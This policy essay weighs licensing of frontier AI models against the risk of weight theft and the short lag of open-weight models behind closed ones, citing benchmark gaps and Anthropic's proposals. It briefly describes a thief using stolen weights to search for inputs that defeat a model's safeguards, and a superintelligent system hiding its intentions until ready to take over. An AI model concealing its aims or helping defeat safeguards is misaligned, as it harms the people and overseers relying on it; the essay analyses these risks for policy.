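*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that companies signed in July 2026, makes the argument about richer targets. It warns that closed models "can be breached" and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. But concentration does not necessarily raise p. If four developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing a frontier model in a year, the chance that at least one does is 34 percent. With two developers, each one's chance would have to reach 19 percent to produce the same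 total. It would reach that level if attackers spread the same effort over half as many companies, so concentration by itself leaves the total unchanged. The total rises if more valuable targets draw more attackers, and falls if two rich companies guard their weights more carefully than four poorer ones would.

The stronger part of the letter's warning concerns S. Someone who has the weights can search for as long as they like for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, then use those inputs against every company that runs the same model. When half the banks in a country depend on Tarn, someone with a stolen copy can use it to practice attacking those banks.

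On the other side, the license's security conditions can lower p. Whether they halve it is a guess.

The formula leaves out the benefits lost to delay. If a model is released six months late, the drugs and software flaws it helps find are also found six months late. Amodei opposes a pause partly because of such benefits. If the delay forgoes 40 units of benefit, licensing must prevent more than 40 units of harm to be worthwhile. The formula also uses an average, which gives no extra weight to the worst outcomes. A government might reasonably give up more to avoid a small chance of an irreversible disaster than to avoid the same expected harm from ordinary fraud.

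### How far a stolen copy is ahead of a free one

S also depends on which models the thief could have downloaded for free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

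The gap is wider for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the previous version, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

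Raschka's estimate of three months may understate how far open models lag on real work. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The gap is probably smaller on public tests partly because developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, to questions they can see.

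Suppose thieves copy Tarn's model on the day of its release, and open-weight developers keep up their pace. After about three months, anyone can download a model that is as good for most purposes, and after six or seven months, one that is as good for hacking. A thief who needs a month to find chips and set up the software has lost about a third of the lead for general use. RAND's most expensive kind of state operation looks like a poor investment for a lead that short, unless the state wants the model specifically for hacking.

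Stealing an unreleased model gives the thief a longer lead. If the theft happens at the start of four months of testing, the thief has about seven months before an open-weight model matches the stolen one overall, and ten to eleven months before one matches it at hacking. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better internal models than the leading Chinese developers. The same article attributes much of the narrow public gap to American companies taking months to release their models while Chinese developers keep improving theirs.

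The thief's advantage may also last if the stolen model can help build its successor, because the thief can keep developing better models while open-weight developers catch up. This takes thousands of chips, so the danger comes mainly from states and large foreign companies.

Mythos, the model that Anthropic held back in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, gives a rough test of how large S might be. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, says that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had crossed the same threshold of hacking ability by around the end of the summer. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits his earlier claim that a leak of Mythos in April would have left the world more or less fine, with more attacks but no sudden change in the kind of risk.

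By the end of October, Lambert was less comfortable with the claim. A rush of critical software flaws had led people to call the month "Black October," and emergency security teams were under strain. He still largely stands by the claim but thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for a costly period of repairs. It helps his case that an attacker needs more than a flaw. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A criminal would still have had to get people to visit a website that carried the attack.

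Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can watch ordinary criminal hacking and respond once the damage appears, even if it reaches billions of dollars. Waiting for evidence would be foolish with a superintelligent system that wanted to take over, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. On this view, S is modest if a fraud ring steals today's models, and enormous if someone steals a much stronger system they can't control.

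### What the gap does to the value of a license

If published models soon match closed ones, theft does less harm, but a license on closed models can also prevent less. Suppose officials refuse to let Tarn release a model because it is too good at hacking. If a Chinese company publishes an equally good one six months later, the refusal has only delayed the harm.

In the illustration, licensing with better security cut H from 100 to 50. If half of the prevented harm happens later anyway through open-weight models, the net reduction is 25. If the gap had been three years, much more of the original reduction would have lasted.

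The length of the review period matters for the same reason. If a license added 90 days to every American release and Chinese developers kept their schedule, Raschka's gap of 93 days would fall to three. American companies would still have better models internally, but the models they released would offer customers little beyond what Chinese models they could download already did. Chinese developers might also fall somewhat behind schedule, since those who distill American models would have to wait for the release.

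AISI describes the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed models can find and fix weaknesses first. Delaying an attack by six months prevents the harm if someone fixes the software in the meantime. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that the spread of open-weight models has largely settled the debate over Mythos and that organizations should prepare for attackers with advanced hacking abilities. That conclusion is premature, because CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

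### Anthropic's proposals on open models and the replies

The benefits of licensing would last longer if it also covered models that anyone can download. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter against restrictions, amid reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

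Amodei answered in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban and that he considered open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that a ban would keep legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models, but those businesses are unlikely to commit cyberattacks or build biological weapons. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will train the strongest model in the world and never publish it, which a ban would not prevent.

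He proposed three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smugglers. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

The testing proposal would allow a regulator to stop a dangerous open-weight model before publication, which a license on closed models can't do. After publication, it is too late. But the most important open-weight publishers are Moonshot and Z.ai, and an American regulator can't make them wait for testing. Anthropic concedes that testing would have to be global and include China. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons is possible, since China would suffer from them too.

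Signatories of the letter object that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company misses. Amodei agrees with them about competition and customer control but doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers.

*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that the security concern is sound and that a capability-based threshold with exemptions for small developers is the right structure, but that AI companies should not set the threshold alone. Its main objection is that keeping weights closed does very little to stop anyone who can pay for a training run or steal another developer's weights, so it delays the outcome without changing it.

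Mishcon de Reya's best example is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models ran without their usual safety filters while the defenders had to use commercial models that restricted the skills they needed. The firm would give vetted professionals fuller access and hold them accountable for how they use it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* similarly calls the current restrictions excessive and probably bad for security in the long run.

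These replies are persuasive about software, where a defender with a good model can find and repair a flaw within weeks, but weaker about biology. Amodei's example is a model that helps someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, when even a very fast vaccine program takes years to protect people. Open models lag closed ones by three to seven months, which is too short to prepare. A license that kept such a model off the American market would help for only that long, unless the developers of the next open-weight model also agreed not to release it.
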